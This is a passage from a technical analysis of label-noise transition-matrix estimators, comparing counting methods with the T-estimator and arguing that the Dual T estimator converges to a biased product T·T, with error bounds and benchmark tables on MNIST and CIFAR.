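The experiments fit this reading. On CIFAR-100 with 45% pair-flip noise, training with the first two losses gave 39.2% accuracy, the same as VolMinNet, and adding the cycle loss raised it to 69.2%. On Clothing1M, where the labelling errors are real, the full method beat VolMinNet by only 0.9 points. Cheng and colleagues set the weight of the cycle loss to 0.3, partly because that value gave the smallest error in the estimated matrix on data with known noise, which someone with only noisy labels could not measure.

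## How precise a fitted probability and a count can be

All the estimators so far use a network's fitted probability, the frequency of a label within a group of examples, or both. Both numbers vary by chance because annotators' errors are random. The argument for counting is that frequencies vary much less, which is true if the dataset has a large group of examples that almost all belong to one class. Otherwise, counting can be as imprecise as fitting.

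### The error of a frequency

If a label has probability p in a group of m examples, its observed frequency has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m). For p = 0.2 and m = 1,000, this is 0.013. Quadrupling the number of examples halves the standard error, and the number of features does not affect it.

*Dual T* describes the counting error as converging to zero exponentially fast. The chance of a large error does fall that fast, but the typical error falls more slowly. With 1,000 examples, the chance that a frequency is off by more than 0.05 is at most 1.4%, and with 4,000 it is at most four in a billion. Over the same increase, the standard error falls only from 0.013 to 0.006.

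### The error of a probability at a single point

To estimate the noisy posterior for one photograph, a method has to use the labels of similar photographs. In the nearest-neighbour method, the fitted probability of "cat" is the share of "cat" labels among the k examples closest to the photograph, so it is a count divided by k.

Reeve and Kabán (2019), in *Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise*, bound the error of this estimate. For n examples spread fairly evenly over a space with d features, the error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

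√(ln(3/δ) / 2k) + ω · (2k/n)^(a/d).

The first term is the chance error of a count of k labels. The second arises because the neighbours' probabilities differ from the photograph's. The number a measures the smoothness of the true posterior, and ω is a constant. If a = 1, the probabilities of two examples differ at most in proportion to the distance between them.

With many features, even the nearest neighbours are far away. Suppose 50,000 examples are spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube, with one dimension per feature. A smaller cube that contains six of them must cover about 41% of the range of every feature.

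A larger k reduces the first term and increases the second. The best choice of k gives an error of order n^(−a/(2a+d)). The table shows the results for 50,000 examples and a = 1, ignoring constants.

| Features | Best number of neighbours | Error | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 | 0.027 | 8 times as much |
| 2 | 220 | 0.067 | 16 times |
| 5 | 22 | 0.21 | 128 times |
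| 10 | 6 | 0.41 | 4,096 times |

The corresponding figure for a frequency over all 50,000 examples, n^(−1/2), is 0.0045.

Stone (1980) proved in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators* that no method can guarantee a faster rate if smoothness is all we know about the posterior. In *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, Stone found the same rate for the average error over all points, and a rate slower by a logarithmic factor for the error at the worst point. Khim, Xu and Singh (2020) proved a matching lower bound for class probabilities in *Multiclass Classification via Class-Weighted Nearest Neighbors*. Their upper bound for nearest neighbours does not grow with the number of classes.

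The T-estimator also searches for the highest probability, which adds some error. For two classes and nearest-neighbour probabilities, Reeve and Kabán show that the search replaces ln(3/δ) with ln(6n/δ) in the error bound and doubles the bound's second term. The rate stays the same apart from a logarithmic factor, but with 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05 the bound roughly doubles.

### When the slow rate does not apply

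The slow rate applies to the hardest posterior of a given smoothness. Real data can be much easier, partly because the number of recorded features can overstate the difficulty. Khim and colleagues show that if the examples lie on a low-dimensional surface, the exponent depends only on the dimension of that surface. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, but natural images probably vary in far fewer ways.

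A correct parametric model also avoids the slow rate. If the posterior has a known form with d unknown coefficients, every example helps to estimate all of them, and the error is of order √(d/n). For ten features and 50,000 examples, this is 0.014. But the model has to be correct for the noisy posterior. An ordinary logistic curve cannot level off at 0.2 and 0.8, so if the noisy posterior does, the fit has an error that more data does not remove.

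Good pretrained features can make a simple model nearly correct. De Juan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise by fitting a logistic regression to features from a large pretrained image network. The T-estimator, using the 97th percentile, had a mean absolute error of 0.009 per entry, compared with 0.008 and 0.006 for their two counting algorithms. The corresponding average total variation distances are 0.045, 0.040 and 0.030, so the gap between the methods was small.

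De Juan and colleagues also reduced the features to between 100 and 1,000 dimensions and trained on only 5,000 examples. The T-estimator's error grew with the dimension, while the errors of the counting algorithms barely changed. They consider this consistent with the slow rate, but logistic regression is a parametric model, so ordinary overfitting could also explain it. With 1,000 features and ten classes, the model has about 10,000 coefficients to fit from 5,000 labels.

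Finally, the posterior may be flat across the neighbours being averaged. Every cat in the running example has a noisy posterior of 0.8, so averaging over distant neighbours does no harm as long as they are cats. The second term of the bound then disappears, and k can be in the thousands. A network that gives all cats nearly the same output can benefit in the same way.

How fast the noise rates can be estimated therefore depends on how common the near-certain examples are. Reeve and Kabán (2019), in *Classification with unknown class-conditional label noise on non-compact feature spaces*, describe three cases for two classes:

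- If each class has a region of positive probability where its members are certain, the error can fall as n^(−1/2), a result they credit to Clayton Scott.
- If the clean posterior approaches 0 and 1 only where examples are rare, the error falls more slowly.
- If the posterior comes arbitrarily close to 0 and 1 but nothing limits how slowly it does so, the error can fall arbitrarily slowly.

Their example of the middle case has a single feature, whose density falls off exponentially away from zero, and a clean posterior of 1/(1 + e^(−τx)). A smaller τ makes near-certain examples rarer. Ignoring constants, their bound on the error of each noise rate with 50,000 examples is 0.067 for τ = 1 and 0.44 for τ = 0.1.

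To estimate the highest noisy posterior, Reeve and Kabán compute the label frequency among the k nearest neighbours of every example, for every k. They subtract √(ln(4n/δ)/k) from each frequency and take the largest result. Without the subtraction, a small group could have the highest frequency by chance, and random error inflates the T-estimator's maximum in the same way. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the amount subtracted is 0.39 for a group of 100 and 0.055 for a group of 5,000. The T-estimator estimates the same peak from fitted probabilities instead of counts. The random errors of the two approaches differ mainly because of the size of the group.

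### Two error bounds

De Juan and colleagues prove one bound for estimators that count labels in a selected region and another for the T-estimator. With clean classes as rows, their Theorem 1 states that a region chosen for class i, with m counted examples, gives

|T̂_ij − T_ij| ≤ C_T · (R_γ + ε_region) + √(2 ln(C/δ) / m)

for all C noisy labels j at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Proposition 1 states that the T-estimator, which copies the fitted probabilities at a selected example x, satisfies

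|T̂_ij − T_ij| ≤ C_T · (R_0 + ε_point) + (largest error of the fitted noisy posterior at x).

In both bounds, C_T is 2 divided by the gap between T_ii and the largest other entry in column i.

| Source of error | Counting in a region | T-estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Impurity | R_γ: the smallest possible share of other classes in a region that holds at least a share γ of the data | R_0: the smallest probability, over all examples, of belonging to another class |
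| Suboptimal selection | ε_region: how much more often labels other than i occur in the chosen region than in the best one | ε_point: how much more probable labels other than i are at the chosen example than at the best one |
| Estimation | Chance error of a frequency from m labels | Error of the fitted probabilities at one point |

The proof for the counting estimator has four steps:

1. Let u be the share of the region that belongs to other classes. The expected label frequencies are a mixture of the rows of T, with weight 1 − u on row i, so each differs from T_ij by at most u. (The published proof uses the looser limit 2u, so C_T could be half as large.)
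2. We can't observe u, but impurity lowers the expected share of label i. This share falls short of T_ii by at least u times the gap in column i, so u is at most the shortfall divided by the gap.
3. The best region falls short of T_ii by at most R_γ, and the chosen region falls short of the best one by ε_region. The total shortfall is therefore at most R_γ + ε_region.
4. The observed frequencies differ from the expected ones only by chance. A standard inequality for repeated independent draws, the Chernoff bound, limits this difference.

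For the T-estimator, the region is the single point x. The first three steps still hold, but there is nothing to count in step 4, so the error of the fitted posterior replaces the counting error.

Both estimators therefore need pure examples. The T-estimator uses the fitted posterior twice, first to select x and then to estimate the transition probabilities. De Juan and colleagues point out that in some cases both its selection error and its estimation error fall only at the slow rate. These rates describe upper limits on the errors, though, and a larger limit does not prove a larger error. If the fitted posterior is accurate for one of the reasons above, the last term of Proposition 1 is small too.

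### The multiplier C_T

With 20% symmetric noise over ten classes, the diagonal entries are 0.8 and the off-diagonal entries are 0.022, so C_T = 2/(0.8 − 0.022) = 2.6. With 45% pair-flip noise, C_T = 2/(0.55 − 0.45) = 20.

Pair-flip noise is so much worse because the class that flips into class i carries label i almost as often as class i does. If a region's share of label i is one percentage point below T_ii, about 1.3% of the region belongs to other classes under the symmetric noise, but under the pair-flip noise it can be 10%. The three relevant entries of the row then become 0.055, 0.54 and 0.405 instead of 0, 0.55 and 0.45. The diagonal entry is off by only 0.01, but the first entry is off by 0.055. The bound allows an error of 0.20.

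The multiplier also applies to the impurity term because label i can be more common in a less pure region. Under the same pair-flip noise, suppose one region is 95% class i and 5% the class that flips into it, while another is 99% class i and 1% a class that never carries label i. Label i makes up 54.5% of the labels in the first region and 54.45% in the second, so a method would choose the first, less pure region even with unlimited data.

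### The guarantee and the typical error

For 1,000 accepted examples, ten classes and 95% confidence, the counting term in Theorem 1 is √(2 ln(200)/1000) = 0.10. The standard error is 0.013 for a diagonal entry of 0.8 and 0.005 for an off-diagonal entry of 0.022. The counting term is larger because it must hold for all ten labels at once with 95% confidence, and because the inequality behind it is loose. A sharper standard inequality gives 0.055.

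Theorem 1 also assumes that the choice of region did not depend on the labels in the count. The threshold algorithm of de Juan and colleagues breaks this assumption because it chooses its cut-off on the same held-out examples it then counts. Their bound replaces 2 ln(C/δ) with 1,000 · (ln(8m₂) + ln(4C/δ)), where m₂ is the number of held-out examples. With 25,000 held-out examples and 1,000 accepted ones, the counting term becomes 4.3, which is useless because no entry can be off by more than 1.

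The large constant comes from the general inequality in the proof, and the actual error is far smaller. In the cats and dogs example, choosing the cut-off this way raised the estimate by only about 0.01 when the minimum group was 500. An analyst who wants the tighter guarantee could choose the cut-off on one part of the data and count on another. The cost-based algorithm does not need this split because it chooses among only about 20 candidates, and its counting term is 0.13.

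Selection can cause more error than counting. For the cost-based algorithm, ε_region is at most the classifier's excess loss divided by the region's share of the data, so small regions need a very good classifier. If the region holds 2% of the data and the average loss is 0.001 above the best possible, ε_region can be as large as 0.05. Multiplying by C_T gives 0.13 under the symmetric noise and 1.0 under the pair-flip noise.

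Whether such a classifier is easier to learn than accurate probabilities depends on how many examples lie near the decision threshold. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, study classifiers that estimate the probability of one class and predict that class when the estimate is at least one half. They assume that the share of examples whose true probability is within t of one half is at most proportional to t^q. The excess error rate of the best such classifier is then of order n^(−a(1+q)/(2a+d)). With ten features, a = 1 and 50,000 examples, this expression equals 0.41 for q = 0 and 0.0045 for q = 5, ignoring constants.

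This result supports the claim in *Dual T* that classes are easier to learn than probabilities, but only if few examples are near the threshold. When q = 0, the number of examples near the threshold is unrestricted, and the guarantee for classification is no better than the one for probabilities.

### How large the group should be

A larger group reduces the counting error but usually includes more examples of other classes. Suppose that, in a dataset of 50,000 examples with 20% symmetric noise and ten classes, the impurity of the best group for a class grows in proportion to its size, from 1% for 500 examples to 10% for 5,000. The diagonal entry then has these errors:

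| Group size | Bias from other classes | Standard error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 700 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| 5,000 | 0.078 | 0.006 | 0.078 |

The combined error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, and it is smallest when the group has about 700 examples. With more data, the group size that minimizes the error grows, but it becomes a smaller share of the dataset.

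De Juan and colleagues describe the general case, in which R_γ shrinks in proportion to γ^r. The best γ is then of order n^(−1/(1+2r)), and the impurity and counting errors together are of order n^(−r/(1+2r)), which is close to n^(−1/2) when r is large. If the class has a completely pure region of fixed size, the impurity term is zero once γ is below that size, and the error falls as n^(−1/2).

The error can shrink at the slow rate again when r is small. Suppose a class has only one anchor point and the clean posterior falls in proportion to the distance from it. A region with a share γ of the data then has a radius of order γ^(1/d), so its impurity is of the same order and r = 1/d. The error becomes n^(−1/(2+d)), which is the slow rate for a = 1. With ten features and 50,000 examples, the best group again has about six members and the error is about 0.41.

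De Juan and colleagues claim that their method avoids the curse of dimensionality, but the number of features can still affect the error through R_γ, even though it does not appear in Theorem 1. Counting avoids the slow rate when a class has many nearly certain examples. This is plausible for clear photographs of cats and less plausible for ambiguous medical images.

### Cells with almost no labels

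A row of T has as many entries as there are classes, so a group large enough to estimate the diagonal entry may be too small to estimate the off-diagonal ones. On CIFAR-100, the dual-T estimator has only about 400 images per class to count. With 20% symmetric noise, each wrong label has a probability of 0.2/99 ≈ 0.002, so its expected count is about 0.8 per class. Even if the network sorts every image into the right class, about 45% of the off-diagonal cells will be empty, 36% will contain one label, and 19% will contain two or more. The estimates can only be 0, 0.0025, 0.005 and so on, while the true value is about 0.002.

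Each cell's error is tiny, but a row has 99 such cells. The table shows the average total variation that chance alone would cause if the sorting were perfect.

| Images per class | Classes | Noise | Expected labels per wrong cell | Average total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10 | 20% symmetric | 89 | 0.011 |
| 400 | 100 | 20% symmetric | 0.8 | 0.097 |
| 400 | 100 | 45% pair-flip | 180 in one cell, 0 in the others | 0.020 |

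Selection is harder under pair-flip noise, which has the larger C_T, but the counts are more precise because all the errors fall into one cell and the zeros in the other 98 wrong cells are exact. An analyst who knew that the noise was symmetric could pool the 99 wrong cells and estimate a single noise rate with a standard error of 0.02, but a counting estimator does not assume symmetry.

In the CIFAR-100 experiments in *Dual T*, the dual-T estimator's error could exceed the T-estimator's when the training sample was small. *Dual T* attributes this to having too few images per class to estimate the counted table. With larger samples, the dual-T estimator was more accurate.

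## When the dual-T estimator is biased

More data reduces the chance error in the counted table, but the dual-T estimate can still converge to the wrong matrix. If a network outputs the exact noisy posterior for every cat and dog, the T-estimator returns the true diagonal of 0.8, but the dual-T estimator returns 0.68, however many photographs there are. A theorem in *Dual T* seems to rule this out.

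### The theorem and its proof

The theorem compares the summed errors of the two estimated matrices when the anchor points are known. It uses three quantities:

- The posterior error Δ₁ is the gap between the fitted and the true probability of a noisy label for one example.
- The counting error Δ₂ is the gap between an entry of the counted table and the value it would have with unlimited data.
- The label-fitting error Δ₃ measures how badly the intermediate class stands in for the noisy label.

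If Δ₁ ≥ Δ₂ + Δ₃ for every training example, the theorem concludes that the dual-T estimator has the smaller error. The proof has five steps:

1. Every fitted probability is off by exactly Δ₁. The T-estimator copies C² of them, so its total error is C²Δ₁.
2. The clean-to-intermediate table has no error, because the network's output defines the intermediate class.
3. The dual-T estimator replaces P(noisy = j | Y′ = l, clean = i) with the counted frequency of label j in group l. This replacement introduces an error of at most Δ₂ + Δ₃.
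4. Each entry of the product averages these errors with weights that sum to one, so the total error is at most C²(Δ₂ + Δ₃).
5. By assumption, this is no more than C²Δ₁.

The published versions of the proof define Δ₃ differently, and step 3 fails under both definitions.

### Two definitions of the label-fitting error

The *Supplementary to "Dual T"* (2020) defines Δ₃ as the probability that the intermediate class differs from the noisy label. If the intermediate class follows the fitted probabilities, as *Dual T* defines it, Δ₃ is at least as large as Δ₁. For example, suppose the network gives a cat the label "cat" with probability 0.97 and the true probability is 0.8. The intermediate class is then "cat" 17 percentage points more often than the noisy label is, so the two must differ at least 17% of the time. The assumption can therefore hold only if Δ₁ and Δ₃ are equal and the counting error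 is zero.

The algorithm counts labels by predicted class, and the predicted class doesn't follow the fitted probabilities. In the running example, a network that recognizes every animal disagrees with 20% of the labels, so Δ₃ is 0.20. The table shows two such networks, ignoring counting error.

| Output for the correct animal | Δ₁ | Δ₃ | Does the assumption hold? | T-estimator's error per entry | Dual-T's error per entry |
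|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.20 | No | 0.17 | 0.018 |
| 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 | Yes | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Dual-T works very well for the overconfident network, but the theorem does not apply to that case. The theorem does apply to the underconfident network, where its conclusion is false. The error is in a step of the proof that multiplies a conditional probability by the probability that the intermediate class equals the noisy label, then drops the clean class from the condition. Dropping the clean class would be justified if the proof had conditioned on the intermediate class equaling the noisy label, but it only multiplies by the probability of that event.

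A later version of *Dual T* redefines Δ₃ as how much the clean class changes the probability of a noisy label once the example and its intermediate class are known. For unmistakable animals this difference is zero, because the photograph already reveals the clean class. If a network outputs 0.81 for the correct animal and the dataset is large enough to make the counting error negligible, Δ₁ is 0.01 and the assumption holds. The T-estimator's error is then 0.01, but the dual-T estimate is 0.81 × 0.8 + 0.19 × 0.2 = 0.686, an error of 0.114.

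The later proof goes wrong when it stops conditioning on the example. Without the photograph, the label depends strongly on the clean class, even given the intermediate class. A cat with the intermediate class "dog" is still labeled "cat" with probability 0.8, whereas only 20% of predicted dogs have that label. Defining Δ₃ as this difference of 0.6 would repair the proof, but the assumption would then hold only if the fitted probabilities were off by at least 0.6.

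### Equal errors and a check on the training set

The proof also assumes that the posterior error has the same size for every example and every label. This is rarely possible, because the errors in one example's probabilities must sum to zero. With three classes, errors of equal size can sum to zero only if they are all zero.

If the fitted probabilities for ten classes were all off by the same amount, five would have to be too high and five too low, because they sum to one. Under 20% symmetric noise, at least four of the five low ones would belong to wrong labels, whose true probability is only 0.022. Since a fitted probability can't be negative, the error could be at most 0.022, which excludes the strongly overconfident networks that dual-T is meant to correct.

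If the errors differ between examples, the T-estimator's error depends on the few examples it selects. The average of Δ₁ over the training set does not measure the error on those examples, so going from that average to C²Δ₁ requires the equal-error assumption. The dual-T side of the comparison is only an upper bound, which can be far above the actual error, so *Dual T* rightly notes that its estimator can still be more accurate when the assumption fails.

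*Dual T* tested the assumption on its two artificial clouds of points, with 20% symmetric and 45% pair-flip noise. A 16-layer network extracted features, and two kinds of classifier used them to make predictions. The counting error was negligible, and the label-fitting error was smaller than the posterior error when the sample was small. The supplement and the later version describe these results in the same words, although they define the label-fitting error differently.

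The test used the training set, which is a problem under the supplement's definition because a network that has memorized its training labels has a label-fitting error of zero there. On the cats and dogs, its posterior error would be 0.2 for the 80% of photographs with correct labels and 0.8 for the rest, or 0.32 on average. The assumption would seem to hold easily, yet both estimators would return the identity matrix. Small samples are also the easiest to memorize, so the test may partly have measured memorization.

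As a second reason to expect the assumption to hold, *Dual T* claims that a network learns a recorded label once the label's fitted probability exceeds 1/C. This is guaranteed only above one half, so with ten classes the largest error the guarantee allows falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The argument also counts reproducing a wrong label as success, such as when the network calls a dog a cat because the dog was labelled "cat".

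### Dropping the clean class

The theorem's difficulties arise because *Dual T* replaces P(noisy = j | Y′ = l, clean = i) with P(noisy = j | Y′ = l). *Dual T* justifies this by supposing that the clean class is less informative about the noisy label than the intermediate class. Under class-dependent noise, this is impossible if the intermediate class depends only on the photograph, because once we know the clean class, neither the photograph nor anything computed from it adds information about the noisy label.

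The replacement can still be exact in two situations:

- **The intermediate class reveals the clean class.** If every photograph in the group "cat" shows a cat, knowing the clean class adds nothing. But the label frequencies in the group are then already the cats' row of T, and the other table is unnecessary.
- **The intermediate class equals the noisy label.** *Dual T* gives this as a sufficient condition, but estimating the clean-to-intermediate table is then the original problem.

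A network that has memorized its training set meets the second condition, but the anchor point then gives the wrong row. The intermediate class is "cat" for 80% of the cats, because 80% of them carry that label, so the correct row is (0.8, 0.2). The network's output for a correctly labelled cat is (1, 0), which reflects the memorized label of that one photograph rather than the proportions across all cats.

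### What the estimate converges to

We can work out exactly where the dual-T estimate ends up with unlimited data. Let A be the clean-to-intermediate table, and let Q be a table whose entry Q_lk is the share of clean class k among the examples with predicted class l. If the network has not memorized individual labels, the label frequencies in each predicted class are a mixture of the rows of T, with the shares in Q as weights. The counted table therefore converges to Q · T, and the dual-T estimate converges to

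A · Q · T.

The T-estimator converges to A, which equals T if the network outputs the noisy posterior at the anchor points. If T is invertible, dual-T is correct only if A · Q is the identity matrix.

This requirement is met only if the network is certain at every anchor point and its predicted class separates the clean classes perfectly. Otherwise the estimate is biased. Diagonal entry i of A · Q averages the share of clean class i over the predicted classes, weighted by the network's output at the anchor point of class i. The average is one only if every predicted class with a positive weight consists entirely of class i. There are as many predicted classes as clean classes, so each clean class can have only one such predicted class, which must receive all the weight.

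Measured by the determinant of the estimated matrix, where a value closer to zero means more noise, dual-T overstates the noise unless the network has memorized some labels. The determinant of a square matrix of probabilities whose rows sum to one has an absolute value of at most 1, so multiplying T by A and Q cannot increase the absolute value of its determinant.

### Four networks on the running example

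The results below are calculated from these definitions, using the 20% noise rate and unmistakable animals. The first, second and fourth networks always predict the correct class.

| Network | Output at the cat anchor point | Counted share of label "cat" among predicted cats | T-estimator's T₁₁ | Dual-T's T₁₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact noisy posterior | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Completely overconfident | 1 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
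| Memorized training set | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Confidence c | c | 0.8 | c | 0.2 + 0.6c |

With the exact posterior, both factors of the dual-T estimate equal T, so their product T · T applies the label noise twice. Its diagonal is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, which gives a noise rate of 32% instead of 20%. Making the network more accurate does not remove this bias, because accurate probabilities cause it.

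The dual-T estimate is exact for the completely overconfident network. Its clean-to-intermediate table is the identity, so the estimate equals the counted table. The network that memorized the noisy labels has the same clean-to-intermediate table, but its counted table is also the identity, so both estimators give the identity matrix, meaning no label noise.

For a network with confidence c, the dual-T error is 0.6(1 − c) and the T-estimator's error is the distance between c and 0.8. The two are equal at c = 0.875, where both are 0.075. Dual-T is better above that value and worse below it, as long as the predicted class stays correct:

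| Confidence c | Dual-T's T₁₁ | Dual-T's error | T-estimator's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 0.97 | 0.782 | 0.018 | 0.17 |

Dual-T is useful because networks trained on noisy labels are often badly overconfident. Anything that improves the fitted probabilities, such as more data or a better-calibrated type of network, makes the T-estimator more accurate and can make dual-T less accurate. *Dual T* describes its method as a way to reduce estimation error, and the method does this for an overconfident network, but its estimate does not approach T as the network improves.

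An analyst can sometimes detect the bias from noisy validation data. If the matrix has 0.68 on the diagonal, a network trained with loss correction can't give the label "cat" a probability above 0.68, although 80% of the cats have that label. Its average cross-entropy is then at least 0.536, compared with 0.500 for a well-fitted network without a matrix. With the estimate of 0.782, the difference is only 0.001, but the error in the matrix is also small. This check works because the example has anchor points. If all the photographs were ambiguous, a matrix could be too noisy and still fit the labels.

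### More classes and other noise patterns

The confidence at which dual-T becomes more accurate than the T-estimator depends on the noise. The table assumes correct predicted classes, unlimited data, and a network that spreads the rest of its probability over the wrong labels in the same proportions as the true noise.

| Noise | True diagonal | Dual-T's diagonal with an exact posterior | Average total variation of that estimate | Dual-T is better above confidence |
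|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, 20% | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.875 |
| Ten classes, 20% symmetric | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| Ten classes, 50% symmetric | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Ten classes, 45% pair-flip | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.71 |

With an exact posterior, the bias is larger under 50% symmetric noise and pair-flip noise than under 20% symmetric noise with ten classes. The network's output must also exceed the true diagonal by more before dual-T does better, by 0.15 and 0.16 in the two noisier settings compared with 0.09. However, a lower true diagonal leaves more room for overconfidence, so the required excess is a smaller share of the distance between the true value and 1, at 31% and 35% compared with 44%.

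The product can badly distort a matrix under pair-flip noise. Suppose the true row for class 1 is 0.55 for label 1 and 0.45 for label 2. With an exact posterior, the dual-T row is 0.30 for label 1, 0.50 for label 2 and 0.20 for label 3. In this estimate, most class 1 examples are mislabelled, label 2 is their most common label, and some carry label 3, although the true probability of label 3 is zero.

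### The reviewers' request for an ablation

One of the four NeurIPS reviewers of *Dual T* suggested measuring the errors of the two tables separately, and asked whether errors in the fitted posterior would affect both tables, since the posterior defines the intermediate class. *Dual T* replies that separate measurements are unnecessary because the clean-to-intermediate table has no estimation error.

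The clean-to-intermediate table can be exact under its own definition and still make the product less accurate. In the running example, the counted table alone gives 0.8 for every network with correct predicted classes. Multiplying it by the clean-to-intermediate table lowers the result to 0.782 if the network's confidence is 0.97, and to 0.68 if its confidence is 0.8. An error in the fitted posterior at an anchor point always changes the clean-to-intermediate table, whereas an error in the fitted posterior changes the counted table only if it changes a predicted class.

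Counting alone is also more accurate than the dual-T estimator when the classifier makes mistakes. If 10% of the photographs in each predicted class show the other animal, the counted table has 0.74 on its diagonal, where the true value is 0.8. With a confidence of 0.97, the dual-T estimate is further off, at 0.726. Both are still much closer to 0.8 than the T-estimator's 0.97.

The clean-to-intermediate table can help when the network has memorized some of the training labels. If it has memorized half of the wrong ones, the counted table has 0.9 on its diagonal, because the network agrees with more labels than it should. The product falls to 0.876 with a confidence of 0.97, and to exactly 0.8 with a confidence of 0.875, where the two errors happen to cancel. But the analyst can't tell from the noisy labels how much memorization there is to offset.

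An ablation could have separated these effects by reporting three estimates for each dataset: the T-estimator's matrix, the counted table and their product. The ablation would be most informative if it also varied training time, because longer training changes both the network's confidence and its memorization.

*Dual T* takes the clean-to-intermediate table from fitted probabilities of noisy labels, which are not close to 0 or 1 when the network is well calibrated. *Dirichlet-based Per-Sample Weighting by Transition Matrix for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) describes dual-T as something close to counting alone, which is a sensible estimator but a different one. It defines the intermediate class as the Bayes-optimal label, meaning the most probable clean class given the features. With perfectly separable classes, that label equals the clean class, so the clean-to-intermediate table is the identity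 and the counted table is T.

The other reviewers raised related doubts. One wanted a proof of the theorem without its assumption, and another asked how, and how much, a classifier's ability to fit noisy labels affects the estimate. *Dual T* partly addresses this question by reporting label-fitting errors for two classifiers. The linear classifier's error was smaller under 45% pair-flip noise than under 20% symmetric noise, while the logistic classifier's was larger. However, these errors do not show how far the resulting matrices are from T.

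The reviewer who had found the dropped condition unclear changed from rejecting to accepting the paper after the authors replied. NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020) called the theory sound and strongly encouraged the authors to make the passages the reviewers named much clearer. No review mentions that an exact posterior produces T · T.

The closest published analysis of this kind of bias is the error bound of de Juan and colleagues, which covers the label frequencies in a group of accepted examples but not the product of those frequencies with a table of fitted probabilities. Dual-T's groups are also likely to be less pure than theirs, because dual-T uses every example in a predicted class, including those near the boundary. De Juan and colleagues say that VolMinNet and the total variation method of Zhang and colleagues have been proved consistent, meaning that their estimates approach T as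 the data grow. Dual-T cannot be proved consistent without further conditions, because in the cats and dogs example its estimate approaches T · T as the fitted posterior approaches the true one.

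## Measured errors on data with known noise

The calculations so far used hypothetical networks. To see how real ones behave, researchers take a clean dataset, corrupt its labels with a matrix they choose, and measure how far each estimate is from that matrix.

### One scale for four measures

The published experiments measure this distance in different units. With K classes, they convert to average total variation as follows:

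| Source | Published measure | Conversion to average total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Average total variation × 100 | Divide by 100 |
| de Juan and colleagues | Mean absolute error per entry | Multiply by K/2 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Summed absolute error divided by K | Divide by 2 |
| *Dual T* | ℓ1 distance, presumably the plain sum of absolute errors | Divide by 2K |

All errors below are in points, meaning hundredths of average total variation, so 0 is exact and 100 is the worst possible.

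The conversion can change which result looks better. One of the counting algorithms of de Juan and colleagues has a mean absolute error of 0.005 on the 26 classes of Letter and 0.008 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but these convert to 6.5 and 4.0 points, so the Letter estimate is worse. Its mean is small because it covers 676 entries, most of them close to zero, but the errors add up along a row. The conversion also magnifies rounding, so an error published to three decimals is uncertain by about 0.7 points on Letter.

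The identity matrix, which assumes that every label is correct, is a baseline that needs no data. If a class is mislabelled at rate r, the identity is off by r in that row, so its error is the average noise rate, or 50 points under 50% noise and 40 under 40%. An estimator whose error is close to the noise rate has probably found almost no noise. The error measures don't show whether an estimate has too much noise or too little, but an estimate with too little can never have an error above the noise rate.

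### The dual-T estimator against the T-estimator

*Dual T* compared its estimator with the T-estimator on its two clouds of points in ten dimensions and on four image sets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Both estimators used the same network design, trained for 100 passes over the data, and each run was repeated five times. The paper plots the error against the number of training examples.

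On the artificial data, the errors of both the T-estimator and dual-T fell as the sample grew, and dual-T's error was always lower. With all the training examples, the T-estimator's error at 45% noise was about twice its error at 20% noise. The identity matrix, which assumes no noise, would give a similar ratio because its entries would be off by 45 and 20 percentage points. The T-estimator was therefore probably missing a large share of the noise at both rates. Dual-T's error stayed below 0.1 at both rates, which is an average of less than 2.5 percentage points per entry if the error is the plain sum over the matrix's four entries.

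These two clouds hardly overlap, so the experiment shows that dual-T corrects an overconfident network when the classes are easy to tell apart. It didn't test classes that overlap more.

On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, dual-T had the smaller error at every sample size. On CIFAR-100, both estimators had larger errors than on the other datasets, and dual-T had the smaller error only with the larger samples. The T-estimator in these tests always used the example with the highest probability. Patrini and colleagues had done so only on some datasets, including CIFAR-100. *Dual T* argues that a comparison on those datasets directly shows its estimator's advantage, but the advantage is least consistent on CIFAR-100.

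### Five estimators under six kinds of noise

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with five estimators, three image sets and ten runs per setting. They tested clean labels and five kinds of noise:

- 50% symmetric noise.
- 40% pair-flip noise.
- Two rounds of pair-flip noise, at 30% and then 20%. A row of the matrix is (0.56, 0.38, 0.06), followed by zeros, so 44% of labels are wrong.
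- Noise in which neighbouring classes are confused in both directions. Each class keeps its label 58% of the time and takes each neighbour's label 21% of the time.
- A random matrix with 50% noise, drawn afresh for each run.

The table gives the errors in points for the first three settings. "Joint, gradient" and "joint, counts" are the two versions of the paper's own total variation method. The first learns the matrix by gradient descent and the second by running counts.

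| Dataset and noise | No-noise guess | T-estimator | T-Revision | Dual-T | Joint, gradient | Joint, counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| MNIST, 50% symmetric | 50 | 34.1 | 32.9 | 7.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| MNIST, 40% pair-flip | 40 | 39.7 | 39.9 | 3.9 | 39.3 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 7.9 |
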